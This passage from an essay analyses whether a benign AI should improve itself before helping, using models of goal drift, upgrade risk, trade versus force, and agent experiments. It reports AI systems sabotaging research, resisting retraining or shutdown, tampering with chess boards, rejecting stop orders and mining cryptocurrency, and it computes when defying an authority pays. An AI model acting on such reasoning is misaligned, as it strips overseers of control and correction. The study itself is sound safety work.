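Faster improvement helps patients only if the improved system still aims to reduce deaths, which the case for improving first assumes without argument. People who train a stronger AI model can't be sure what it will end up pursuing. Researchers call the task of making it pursue what they intend "alignment". A system that builds a stronger successor takes on the developer's role and faces the same problem.

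Salib argues that this problem should deter most AIs from improving themselves at all. The usual case for danger from AI rests on three claims: a system of any ability can have any goal, systems with different goals come into conflict over resources, and alignment is hard. These claims hold whether the builder is a person or a machine, so if they give people a reason to be wary of building a more capable AI, they give an AI the same reason.

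### How a successor ends up with a different goal

In Salib's first example, an AI that makes paperclips builds a stronger system to collect steel, and the new system takes apart the hardware the original AI runs on. The obvious remedy is to give the new system the same goal. An AI seems able to do this easily, because its objective function, the formula that scores its behaviour in training, is code it could copy.

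But the formula can reward one thing while the system learns to value another, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In an experiment that Salib describes, training rewarded an AI only for opening chests, and each key it collected could open one chest. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key let the AI open more chests. When it later faced twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

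Salib expects that capable systems will normally lose the intended goal. Many different goals earn the same reward in training, so a system is likely to learn one of the others first. Concrete goals are also easier to plan around than abstract ones. For instance, people plan their mornings around food rather than around spreading their genes, although natural selection "rewarded" only the spread of genes.

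Suppose the paperclip AI learned to value bending metal into clips. It trains a successor with the same formula, and the successor discovers that casting clips is faster and comes to value casting. This is a success under the formula because there are more paperclips, but the first AI, which cares about bending, has created an opponent. In the disease case, the health authority might score the system by the number of deaths its hospitals record. The first system learns to treat patients well. A more inventive successor, scored the same way, could learn to discharge people shortly before they die.

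The first system can't ensure that the improved one keeps its learned goal by copying the goal directly, because nobody can reliably find a goal among a network's weights. Salib concludes that aligning a successor is about as hard for an AI as for people.

### Retraining, copies and faster hardware

An AI that retrained itself instead of building a separate successor would still risk losing its goal. Salib's concern is whether the later system pursues the earlier one's goal, not whether the two count as the same system. Retraining may carry less risk than training a new system from scratch, because it starts from weights that already produce the old goal.

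An AI could also run many exact copies of itself, which would have identical goals. But if the goal is "maximise the metal that I bend", each copy wants to do the bending itself, and the copies become rivals. Large groups, such as companies and governments, can also behave in ways that none of their members want. A thousand copies of the disease system might each order a reserve of a scarce drug and leave the hospitals without any, even though every copy wants fewer deaths.

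Salib considers faster hardware a limited and fairly safe improvement, but speed alone could change a system's priorities. A simulated human brain running very fast would find the outside world painfully slow and might behave quite differently from the original person. A system working on disease that thought a thousand times faster might start neglecting clinical trials because each one seemed to take so long.

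A system can run into the same problem without deciding to improve itself. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a study of agents that are part of the world they act on, points out that an agent searching for a good plan may create other goal-seeking processes inside itself, possibly by accident. According to the paper, the agent has to either avoid creating these processes or keep them weak, contained or fully aligned with its own goals.

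### Which ability comes first

An AI could gain the three abilities Salib describes (improving itself, recognising the risk that the improved version loses the goal, and aligning that version) in six different orders. Only some of these orders would lead it to hold back from improving itself. The table shows Salib's initial danger ratings, which are for an AI whose goals conflict with people's.

| Order of the abilities | What the AI does | Danger to people |
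|---|---|---|
| Improve, recognise, align | Improves for a while, then pauses until it can align a successor | Moderate |
| Improve, align, recognise | Improves as far as possible without pausing | High |
| Recognise, improve, align | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
| Recognise, align, improve | Waits until it can both align and improve | Low |
| Align, recognise, improve | Improves as far as possible once it can | High |
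| Align, improve, recognise | Improves as far as possible once it can | High |

Salib thinks "recognise, improve, align" is by far the most likely order, because easier abilities should arrive first. Most people can follow the argument that a misaligned AI would be dangerous, only a few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. The other orders would mostly be good news if they were likely. If alignment were easier than improving AI, for example, people should solve it soon, since they can already improve AI.

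Salib therefore predicted in 2024 that progress would level off at roughly human ability, "at least if the AIs have any say". Progress has not levelled off so far, but the prediction remains untested because people still order and direct the work on new models. Any reluctance AI systems may have to build their successors has not visibly delayed that work.

Salib's argument has two weaknesses. First, Salib notes that GPT-4 could already explain why one AI might endanger another, but a system could give that explanation and never apply it to its own retraining. Second, Salib expects the AI to wait until it has solved alignment, but a system that maximises expected good would accept some risk of its goal changing if the improvement were large enough.

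### An AI that leaves power alone

Gans (2017) had already reached a similar conclusion in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, using an economic model in which a stronger agent can take everything from any weaker one. A new paperclip AI has no strength, so it might want to gain some and seize resources for making paperclips.

Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with specialised goals. To gain power, an AI that wants to make paperclips would therefore need a specialist whose only goal is power. Once switched on, that specialist would be stronger than the paperclip AI and would take its resources, so the paperclip AI could no longer make any paperclips. For this reason, the paperclip AI never switches it on. It will switch on a research specialist, because that system can't take anything by force and the paperclip AI can withhold resources from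 it.

Salib disputes this model's assumptions that an AI can improve only by creating narrow models specialised in power and that it can't solve alignment. He slightly overstates the first assumption, since Gans also allows research specialists, but an AI might well retrain itself without using any specialist. Gans acknowledges that the danger returns if an AI can learn and still commit itself to its original goal, and leaves open whether it can.

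Gans considers telling the specialist to hand over what it gains and then switch itself off. But the specialist could never be certain it was no longer needed, and switching off would be irreversible, so it might keep accumulating power just in case. This is a reason to expect trouble, but it doesn't rule out an AI designing a safer specialist.

Even if Gans is right, the model offers little reassurance that an AI would help people promptly. A system working on a disease could avoid power and still use one research specialist after another while its patients waited.

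### What changes when the goal is benign

Gans's control problem arises only if the new AI has different interests from its creator, wants more resources than its creator and anyone weaker hold, and is stronger than its creator. A benign agent that builds a successor with the same goal doesn't meet the first condition. If the disease system saves 1,000 people a year and its replacement would save 2,000, stepping aside is a yearly loss of 1,000 for a system that counts only its own rescues, but a gain of 1,000 for one that values people's lives whoever saves them. Salib accepts in a footnote that an AI might "accept replacement gladly" if its successor were perfectly aligned with its highest priorities.

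So the rivalry in Salib's argument disappears for an agent of this kind, but training might not produce one. Salib expects learned goals to refer to the system itself, because rewarding a system for everything anyone achieves would teach it very little. A medical AI that learned from its own patients' results might come to value "patients I save". Achieving that goal would still be good for people, but the goal could lead the system to compete with better doctors, including human ones, for patients.

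Drift, on the other hand, may be worse for a benign agent than for a paperclip maker. The number of paperclips can't fall below zero, so a drifted successor can do no worse by the paperclip maker's standard than make none. The disease system's successor could do worse than save nobody, by killing people who would otherwise have stayed healthy.

The concern about drift applies equally to upgrades that people order. Salib suggests that AIs might sabotage human research on better AI by corrupting data or adding bugs, because a stronger AI could endanger them and because people stop running obsolete models. An impersonal benign agent does not object to becoming obsolete, but it may still expect the new model to be dangerous. If the disease system thought that the authority's planned retraining would corrupt its goal, it would have a reason to resist people who also want fewer deaths. A corrigible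 system would tell them about the danger and let them decide.

### How much risk an upgrade is worth

Suppose a quick upgrade would double the good a system does but has a probability p of causing its goal to drift. If the system would do 1 unit of good without the upgrade and none after drifting, the expected result of upgrading is 2(1 − p), which is greater than 1 when p is below 50%. If a drifted system would instead do as much harm as the upgraded one would have done good, the expected result is 2(1 − p) − 2p, which is greater than 1 only when p is below 25%.

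More generally, if an upgrade multiplies the good by k and drift would do harm h, the system should upgrade when the probability of drift, p, is below (k − 1)/(k + h). A 20% improvement justifies a risk of up to about 17% if drift is harmless, and 8% if drift does as much harm as the upgraded system would have done good. The limits are lower when the upgrade takes time. In the ten-year programme, a year of retraining raised the number of people saved from 10,000 to 10,800, so the system should accept a risk of at most 7.4% if drift is harmless, or 3.7% if it does equal harm.

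A very large improvement can seem worthwhile even when the system will probably lose its goal. A hundredfold upgrade justifies a 98% chance of drift if a drifted system would do nothing. But if a drifted system would do as much harm as the improved system would have done good, no upgrade justifies a 50% risk.

These limits compare upgrading now with never upgrading, but upgrading later may be better than either. With p at 20% and harmless drift, doubling at the start of the ten-year programme would save an expected 16,000 people. If the system treated patients for a year before upgrading, while engineers tested the upgrade and cut the risk to 5%, it would save an expected 18,100. An agent that cares about its goal may therefore pause for safety work, as Salib predicts, but it will end the pause when further testing is no longer worth the delay.

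Repeated upgrades compound the risk. The next table assumes that each upgrade doubles the system's ability and has a 10% chance of causing drift, and that later upgrades never restore a lost goal.

| Upgrades | Chance that the goal is intact | Expected good if drift does nothing | Expected good if drift does equal harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 73% | 5.8 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 59% | 18.9 | 5.8 |
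| 7 | 48% | 61 | −5.6 |
| 10 | 35% | 357 | −310 |

If drift only stops the good work, each upgrade raises the expected total good, even though the goal becomes less likely to survive. A system that maximises expected good would therefore keep upgrading until it had almost certainly lost its goal, because of a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. If drift instead does as much harm as the system would otherwise have done good, five upgrades give the best expected result, and seven are worse than none.

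The system and the people responsible for it can accept all these numbers and still disagree about the sixth upgrade. A system that is sure its goal is intact faces the same 10% risk as it did the first time, so under the one-upgrade rule it should go ahead. The people responsible can't see whether the goal is intact, so for them there is a 41% chance that the upgrade would double the power of a harmful system. The system's confidence should not reassure them much, because a system that had lost its goal might be just as sure.

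To keep a 90% chance that the goal survives a hundred upgrades, the risk from each one would have to be about 0.1%.

### Smaller steps, temporary copies and backups

In an online discussion of a shorter version of Salib's paper, one commenter observed that people already improve themselves with medication, meditation and deliberate practice, mostly without anything going terribly wrong. A human mind running on a computer could start with faster processors and more memory, then add a calculator or a search engine. These additions might make it clever enough to check whether deeper changes were safe. Another commenter listed ways to improve without handing control to a successor, such as learning more about the world or training narrow AI tools.

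Salib agreed that some improvements are less risky and limited his claim to those that could plausibly cause unplanned changes in goals. He thought the safer kinds were less likely to transform what an AI can do. Still, his concession is a large one in the disease case, because the system might need no improvements beyond trial data, a faster computer and a good image-reading tool for a long time.

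Splitting a risky upgrade into small steps doesn't by itself make it safe. Ten steps of about 7% each double a system's ability. If each step has a 6.7% chance of causing drift, the goal has a 50% chance of surviving all ten, the same as in a single doubling at the 50% limit. Small steps help if the risk per step shrinks faster than the gain per step, or if somebody checks the goal after each step and can undo the change.

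A lost goal might be difficult to restore. When a commenter proposed gradual changes with regular backups, Salib replied that a system with a new goal would try to keep that goal and would not restore the old version. Someone else therefore has to hold the backup and be able to use it. If they can, the acceptable risk of drift is much higher. Suppose that the people running the ten-year programme would notice drift after one year and restore the original system. Doubling the system's effectiveness would then be worth a risk of up to 91% if the drifted system did nothing in that year, and up to 77% if it did as much harm as the improved system would have done good.

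Copies could keep the goal if they didn't last long enough to change. A commenter suggested deleting each copy after a short time or when it finished its task, and forbidding copies of copies. The AI could use the copies to work on a more permanent solution to alignment. This wouldn't remove every risk, but the commenter expected an AI to consider it safe enough if it was under pressure from competitors or in danger of being discovered and shut down.

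### When a competitor won't wait

Competition could produce stronger successors even if most AIs refrained from building them. In *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively self-improving*, KvmanThinking (2025) asked how an AI could improve itself without losing its goals. One commenter answered that if 99 of 100 agents hold back, the remaining one will build the successor, either because it doesn't care what the successor pursues or because it wrongly believes the successor will share its goals.

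KvmanThinking replied that any agent with goals cares whether its successor advances them. Others doubted that real AI agents have such stable goals. One wrote that an agent told to make a piece of graphics-chip code run faster will usually test and rewrite the code, and is very unlikely to ask whether the code will help train a future competitor. This describes present agents better than Salib's careful planner does, and it implies that agents' own caution about drift offers people little protection.

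Salib thinks AIs might avoid an arms race more easily than people do, because they could show one another their code to prove their intentions and because there might be only a few of them at first. Both advantages fade as companies build more systems, and showing the code helps only if the other AIs can understand it.

Competition can also lead a careful, benign agent to accept more risk. If there is a 30% chance that a rival will end its work unless it upgrades, the good it can expect without upgrading falls from 1 to 0.7. If an upgrade would double its good and remove that threat, it would accept up to a 65% risk of harmless drift, instead of 50%. Several benign systems reasoning this way could all lose their goals by upgrading to protect themselves from one another.

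### Why trust is hard to prove

A system could avoid gambling if it could prove that its successor would be safe. The LessWrong entry *tiling agents* defines them as agents that build similar or slightly better versions of themselves, which then do the same. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New report* (2015) describes the wider problem of reasoning reliably about far more intelligent future versions of oneself.

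Suppose the disease system acts only when it can prove an action is safe, and its successor would follow the same rule with the same axioms. The system can't check every treatment the successor will choose, because if it could work them all out in advance, it wouldn't need the successor. Instead, it has to argue in general terms that the successor will take only actions it has proved safe, that whatever the successor proves is true, and that its actions will therefore be safe.

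The Löbian obstacle rules out the blanket assumption that "whatever it proves is true". By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can reason about its own proofs can prove "if X is provable, then X is true" only when it can already prove X. A system that accepted this sentence for every X could therefore prove every X, including falsehoods. The disease system could prove that a successor with weaker axioms is trustworthy, but then each generation could prove less than the one before.

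An agent that reasons with probabilities may avoid the obstacle. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self, given the chance. They prove that certain agents that maximise expected utility have this trust. Their simplest result is for an agent that chooses its whole future policy at once, so it never relies on a later decision it can't predict.

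Demski and colleagues' result for an agent that makes its decisions one at a time needs an extra assumption, because such an agent can fail to cooperate with itself. Suppose it must choose between two buttons twice, with no memory of its first choice. It wins $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it will press red this time too. Demski and colleagues have to assume that the agent never fails in this way, which they call "bold and unjustifiable". Their model also treats every self-modification as certain to work as intended, so it excludes accidental drift, the main danger when a neural network retrains itself.

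## How helping early can build capability

A system that keeps working while it improves lets people watch how it treats patients, even if they can't prove that the improved system is safe. It may also improve faster. The timing calculations left out this speedup because they assumed that helping doesn't make a system more capable. In practice, a system can use its work to learn its job, find out what people want, earn money and computing power, and build a record that persuades people to permit more.

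### What patients teach

IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* attributes most small improvements in things like cars to hands-on builders and users, so a product tends to get better the more people use it. The idea that a machine should learn by instruction and practice is older than the field of AI. The AI researcher J. Storrs Hall (2007) recalls in *Self-improving AI* Alan Turing's 1950 estimate that sixty programmers might need fifty years to write an adult mind directly. Turing proposed writing a child's mind and teaching it instead. Hall puts the teaching at less than 1% of the effort.

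Practice can even improve a system without reducing the number of people it helps. In the earlier example, the system doesn't know which of two drugs saves 80 patients in 100 and which saves 60. If it gives each drug to half of its first hundred patients, it saves 70 on average, the same number as if it had picked one drug at random for all of them. It can then identify the better drug about 99 times in 100. If it had left those hundred patients untreated while it studied the drugs, 70 more of them would have died on average.

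But the system learns from patients only about the work it does with them. Giving people existing drugs may reveal a rare side effect, but it won't teach the system how to design a new drug. The system must also be able to learn from its cases. Many AI models don't change while they serve users, so practice leads to improvement only if a developer collects the results and uses them to train the next version.

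Patients can also show the system which improvements are worth making. For example, getting better at a treatment that requires long hospital stays would be wasted effort if most patients turned out to refuse the stays. Assistance games formalize this point mathematically.

Suppose such mistakes halve the growth rate g, from 0.2 to 0.1, until the system has treated patients for a year. In a ten-year programme, a rate of 0.1 is too low to justify spending any time on improvement, so a system whose rate stayed at 0.1 could save at most 10,000 people. A system that treats patients for one year, improves for four and treats patients again for five saves about 12,100. The best order is then to help, improve and help again, which a rule with a single switching date doesn't allow.

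### What work pays for

A system that treats patients can earn fees and use them to buy processors. Similarly, an AI company that gave all its computing power to research would lose the customer payments it uses to buy more processors.

Useful work can also earn a system permission to use more resources for improving itself. The health authority may allow an untried system ten processors for research and offer a hundred to one that has treated patients well for a year. If so, a system that insists on improving first will have only a tenth as many processors to do it with. Helping first has this advantage only if the system improves itself with permission, since a system that takes processors without asking doesn't need the authority's trust until it is discovered.

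### A new switching date

Let h be the rate at which capability grows while the system helps. A day of improvement then raises later capability by g − h instead of g, because the system would also have learned something by spending the day on treatment. Another day of improvement is worthwhile if this gain, multiplied by all the help still to come, exceeds the help lost today. Without discounting, the two are equal when (1/h) × ln(g/(g − h)) years remain, so the system should start helping then.

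This is the earlier discounting formula with h in place of r. Learning on the job at a rate of 0.1 therefore brings the first treatment forward by exactly as much as a discount rate of 0.1 would. The table shows results for invented rates.

| Growth while improving (g) | Growth while helping (h) | Length of the helping phase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 1.4 years |
| 0.7 | 0.35 | 2.0 years |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 3.2 years |
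| 0.2 | 0 | 5.0 years |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 6.9 years |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 10.1 years |

As h approaches g, the helping phase grows without limit, so for a programme of any length, the system should help from the start once h is close enough to g. When full-time improvement is fast, though, h has to be very close. At g = 0.7, a system that learned half as fast on the job would still make patients wait eight years in a ten-year programme. It would treat them from the first day only if h were within about 0.1% of g.

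Slower growth makes learning on the job much more important. At g = 0.2, the system should treat patients throughout a ten-year programme if h is at least about 0.16. Extending the programme every year would then no longer keep postponing treatment, because the system doesn't wait until the end is near to start.

Even at h = 0.1, treating patients from the start saves only 7% fewer people than improving for three years first (17,200 compared with about 18,500). Without any learning on the job, treating patients from the start would save 26% fewer than the best plan.

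A constant h is a simplification, since the system probably learns more from its first thousand cases than from the next thousand. If h starts above g and then falls below it, the system should again start by helping, then improve itself, then return to helping.

### Earning improvements or making them

In his 2009 essay *Singularity, part 3*, published by the Foresight Institute, Hall argues that an AI should earn its improvements through trade, which his 2007 paper doesn't discuss. The essay draws on a paper he gave at a 2008 conference. Hall treats the AI as an investor deciding how much of its resources to reinvest. He assumes that it does research as well as one person, and that some 30,000 people in cognitive science improve their models about as fast as computer hardware improves, which he puts at 60% a year.

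One person's share of that progress is 0.002% a year, so an AI that worked only on itself would hardly change. If it worked as an accountant and spent its salary on new hardware, it would benefit from the whole industry's progress. In the timing rule, h is far greater than g, so the AI should work from the first day. Even an AI that excelled at designing hardware should sell its designs and buy its software.

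Hall argues that as such an AI grows, the point at which it would do better without the market will keep moving away, because the market will be growing too. The AI may get better at building chips, for example, but so will Intel. Once AIs cost less than the people they match, companies will put more and more of them to work on research.

The conclusion would be much the same with 300 researchers instead of 30,000, because a lone AI would still improve itself by only 0.2% a year. It depends much more on there being only one AI, and software is easy to copy. The Foresight Institute essay also describes a scenario in which all 30,000 researchers create AIs that can do their jobs, then resign, and their salaries go to servers for the AIs. With hardware and software both improving, the AIs would do the work of about five billion people ten years later. This growth corresponds to a g of about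 1.2. At that rate, a system that learned nothing on the job would help people only in the last ten months. Hall considers this scenario an upper bound, and it still relies on someone else paying the salaries that fund the AIs' servers.

Part of Hall's evidence is now out of date. He reasoned in 2009 that if AI could easily improve software, programmers would already have assistants that made them drastically more productive, and he saw only steady progress. Programmers now have such assistants, and Anthropic's staff say theirs make them much more productive. But AI companies also sell these assistants to other programmers, which fits Hall's expectation that such advances soon reach everybody.

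Hall's 2007 paper gives a different reason for an AI to stay in contact with others. A fast learner needs a strong bias towards certain kinds of explanation, but that bias can trap it in a mistaken view. Hall cites AM and Eurisko, two programs that at first seemed to learn well and then stalled. A scientific community can escape such traps because its members have different biases. He concludes that unlimited self-improvement would take a community of AIs at the level of research scientists, so it would come more slowly than some people feared. A system that improved in isolation would lose the colleagues who might notice that it was stuck.

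A report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute describes a way to develop AI in which no single system has to choose between improving itself and helping people. AI systems provide services, including the tasks that make up AI research, and improvement happens across the whole network instead of inside one agent. Some systems could then treat patients while others did research, though people would still have to divide the processors between the two.

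### The firm that keeps its tools

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts in which Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2008 about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are useful for improving one another and plans to spend millions improving them. It may sell some minor patents, but it will keep the main improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it could enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

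The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968, Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Its tools hadn't made it radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson thought this was because most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

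Yudkowsky replied that UberTool would need an innovation on the scale of animal brains, human brains, farming or industry, and he thought even farming was too low a standard. He would also be suspicious if the company talked about its return on investment, because people who believed in such a plan wouldn't do that. To explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't, he pointed to how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work, and how much each success helps bring about the next. Hanson didn't see why AIs would have more of this cumulative advantage than teams of people with tools.

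Neither had any measurements. Cunningham and colleagues' recent estimate favours Hanson, since it implies that AI's help is still too weak to keep progress accelerating without more people or chips, which a company that sold nothing would struggle to pay for. But the estimate is imprecise, and a closed company with a much stronger feedback loop could still prove him wrong.

*Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* points out that a closed project can win only if self-improvement is the fastest route to a better AI. If an AI could improve faster by trading, its progress would stay tied to that of the wider economy. The leading project may also have a large advantage over the next if developers keep their algorithms secret, whereas sharing or licensing them lets anyone assemble a leading AI as soon as it is profitable.

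A firm can grow faster by selling its tools and still lose most of its lead. Suppose two firms start out equally capable. If the first keeps its tools to itself, its capability grows by 30% a year and its rival's by 10%, so after ten years it is about five times as capable as the rival. If it sells the tools, the income and users' suggestions raise its growth to 40%, but the tools also raise the rival's growth to 35%. After ten years, the first firm is about twice as capable as it would have been if it had kept the tools, but only about 1.4 times as capable as its rival.

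A firm that wants to dominate its industry should keep the tools to itself, but the disease system should sell them or give them away, because patients also benefit from a rival's progress. In the debate, Yudkowsky listed shared values as one thing that makes competitors more willing to share information. He thought this was why Engelbart was more likely to share the mouse than AI projects with different values would be to cooperate. A benign system might still keep a tool secret if it feared what a rival would do with it.

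### When taking pays better than trading

So far, the system has traded for what it gets. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example of why even a far superior AI might trade with people. A person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video. An AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and swaps it for two of the AI's hamburgers, the person saves 10,000 joules and the AI saves 10, even though the AI is better at both jobs. But if arranging the swap took the AI more than 10 joules, it would do better to make its own video.

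Benson-Tilsen and Soares raise a more serious objection, partly in answer to Hall's prediction in the book *Beyond AI* that powerful AIs would behave ethically in order to gain from trade. In their model, an agent trades only while trade gets it more than force or other means would. They think it is reasonable to expect trade as long as the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

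Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, replies that even an AI that gives human welfare no weight may have reason not to take everything people produce, because they would then have little reason to produce more. Suppose it could take either 100 units this year and 20 in each later year, or 60 every year. The second option is better for the AI if it values next year's units more than half as much as this year's. People could also produce only what they need to live on until the AI pays in advance for more.

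Thompson warns that making AIs short-sighted, which some researchers propose for safety, could make powerful ones more predatory. A patient AI is less likely to plunder, but it has more reason to improve itself before helping people. The argument that patience discourages plunder works only while people's output is worth more to the AI than what it could make from their land and materials.

The objection that an agent could take by force instead of trading is weaker if the agent values the people it would trade with. Suppose trading would add 6 units to the agent's other aims and make people 4 units better off, while taking would add 10 units and make them 8 units worse off. An agent indifferent to people would take. An agent that valued each unit of people's welfare at w units of its other aims would prefer to trade when 6 + 4w is greater than 10 − 8w, so when w is above one third.

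What the agent values about people also matters. In the Bit Universe, an agent that cares about a region tries to fill it with 1s, even if the people there wanted some 0s. A disease system that counted only deaths would value the lives of a university's staff as highly as anyone's, but it might still seize the university's computers if the money it saved on rent would treat more patients than the university's research would have saved.

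Force can also fail. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that an AI with only a fair chance of overpowering people has less motive to try than a very powerful AI would. It has to compare the expected value of aggression with that of cooperation. If winning is worth 100, losing 0 and cooperating 60, aggression is the better choice only when the chance of winning is above 60%. Shulman suggests building systems whose demands people can easily satisfy, and making credible commitments that narrow the gap between the value of cooperating and the value of winning. If cooperating were worth 95 in this example, the AI would need a chance of winning above 95%.

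Learning on the job narrows this gap for a benign system too. Suppose that g is 0.2 and the authority wants the system to treat patients throughout the ten-year programme, but the system could try to improve itself first without permission. If the attempt fails, the authority shuts it down before it saves anyone. When treatment teaches the system nothing (h = 0), it saves 10,000 people by obeying and 13,600 if it defies the authority and succeeds, so defiance saves more people on average if its chance of success is above 74%. When h = 0.1, it saves 17,200 by obeying and 18,500 by succeeding in defiance, which raises the threshold to 93%. Both thresholds are lower if the authority would replace the system after shutting it down, because a benign system would count the patients its replacement saved.

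### Help that ends when trust is won

A record of good work is weaker evidence than it seems that a system will keep helping once it no longer needs anyone's permission. Suppose nine in ten systems would keep helping at that point and one in ten would stop. If both kinds help equally well while they need permission, the odds that a system with five perfect years will keep helping are still nine to one. The record does rule out systems that are incompetent or too impatient to pretend to be helpful.

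A system can stop helping without being malicious. Suppose the disease system believes that research should come first, but the authority wants to see results before it allows any research. The system treats patients well for two years, and the authority then lets it set its own schedule for the remaining eight. If g is 0.2 and treatment teaches it nothing, it will spend the next three years on research. Its goal hasn't changed and its arithmetic is correct, but the authority had expected it to keep treating patients. Without an order to continue, it would do so only if treatment still taught it enough, which here means an h of at least about 0.13.

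## What AI agents do when given harmless tasks

The disease system is imaginary, but researchers have studied real AI agents, which are language models that can run commands, browse the web and use other software to carry out a task. Direct evidence that such an agent improves itself first would have to meet four conditions.

1. Benign goal: the agent is working towards something that would be good for people.
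2. Real choice: it can help now or make itself more capable, and each takes time from the other.
3. Postponed help: it chooses improvement, and somebody gets help later than they could have.
4. No instruction: nobody told it to improve itself or hinted that it should.

A harmless task doesn't automatically pass the first test. For example, nobody is waiting for the result of a chess game, so if an agent spends all afternoon preparing for one, we learn little about how it would treat patients. The fourth test matters because language models readily follow suggestions. If an experimenter writes "achieve your goal at all costs" in the prompt, the experiment may only measure obedience.

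### Asking models what they would do

In the earliest experiments, researchers asked language models what they wanted. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic had language models write large sets of test questions for other models, including some about whether they wanted things such as self-improvement. The answers are weak evidence. Language models learn from human writing, which includes plenty of fiction about machines that want to grow, so a model that says yes may only be imitating those machines. Its answer may change if the question is worded differently. A model can also say it would like to be smarter without having to give anything up.

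InstrumentalEval, a benchmark that He and colleagues published in 2025, prompts models for plans instead of wishes. It has 76 short scenarios, and a second AI model judges whether each reply contains the kind of reasoning that instrumental convergence predicts. The scenarios cover avoiding shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned and deceiving people. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) classes 37 of the 76 as having a socially good purpose, so about half pass the first test. But no category covers self-improvement as such, and the model only writes a reply, so the benchmark can't show it actually making anyone wait for help.

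Alparslan and colleagues used the benchmark to follow a small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through 16 stages of its later training. Much of that training was reinforcement learning on problems with answers that a program can check. The share of replies with instrumental reasoning rose from 25% (19 scenarios) before this training to 46% (35) early in it, then fell to 12% (9) in the final version. Because this training rewards success, one might have expected a steady rise.

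The height of the peak is uncertain because a second AI judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the replies at that stage, little better than chance. The two agreed on 88% of the final model's replies, so the low rate at the end is more reliable.

The wording of the prompt can matter more than training. In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) added one of two short endings to the same scenarios. The first encouraged the model to prioritize its objective and keep control of the resources it needed. The second required it to be open about its actions and accept being overridden. A mid-sized Qwen3 model showed instrumental reasoning in 82% of its replies with the first ending and fewer than 3% with the second, partly because it refused about a fifth of the tasks outright when given the second ending.

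This 79-percentage-point gap is more than twice the drop that Alparslan and colleagues found between the peak and the final model, although the models and judges differ. Both endings push the model in some direction, so neither figure shows what it would do without a push.

### Agents that can act

Simulations show how agents act as well as what they say. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) placed two agents in a simulated world where energy was running out. Each agent could share its energy or attack the other to take some. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, but in only 17% when the prompt called the situation a game. The published averages are consistent with six trials per version, which would mean five attacks in one version and one in the other. Five other models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, never attacked in either version.

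*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes two other kinds of test. In one, agents playing against a strong chess program occasionally changed the board in their own favour, especially after researchers told them they could not win normally. In the other, models working through maths problems sometimes overwrote a command that would have shut them down. Some of these agents resisted shutdown, like Omohundro's chess robot. But the agents in both tests broke rules to win or carry on with a task, and none put the task aside to become more capable.

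Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, tested seven models on the more ordinary work of maintaining a Linux computer, such as creating a user account or stopping a program that was using too much processing power. Each model did ten tasks in a row, ten times in each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 tasks. The agents could complete the tasks with the access they had, but extra access or resources might have seemed useful.

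An AI judge looked for power-seeking, defined as taking resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the task required. It flagged 51 tasks, and human reviewers confirmed 40 of them, or 1.4% of the total. After correction for the judge's errors, the rates for individual models ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of Gemini's cases look more like confusion than an attempt to gain power, because it could see a list of upcoming tasks and would start the next one before anyone asked. When the researchers explicitly told Gemini to seek power, the judge flagged all 40 runs, so the judge can at least recognise blatant cases.

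Changing the prompt had little effect. The judge flagged 2% of tasks with the plain prompt and 1% when the prompt included a threat to terminate the agent if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. It flagged 2.1% when the prompt included a warning that people would check for shortcuts, with or without the threat.

Claude Opus 4.6 often responded to the threat by checking its pass rate and repairing earlier failures to avoid being terminated. But Azarm and colleagues found that it always finished its assigned task first.

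We can't tell from these results whether the models would improve themselves first if that were worthwhile. Each task allowed at most 25 turns, and under the timing rule, an agent should start a short enough job at once. On such tasks, an agent that followed the rule perfectly would behave like one that had never considered improving itself. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released much more capable models since the ones in this test.

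The same experiment produced a more worrying result when the researchers interrupted some tasks with a security alert that included the correct code and told the agent to stop. Opus 4.6 rejected 60–70% of these alerts, usually because it took them for attempts to trick it. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. A health authority that wanted to end a research phase early could face the same problem, even if the system wasn't trying to prolong its research.

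Outside such tests, at least one agent has taken computing power during its training. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that an agent used graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency, although no prompt mentioned mining. The paper calls this one of the "instrumental side effects" of training an agent to use tools. But the agent diverted the computing power from training, so if the mining had any effect on the agent's improvement, it would have slowed it.

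### The Hugging Face incident

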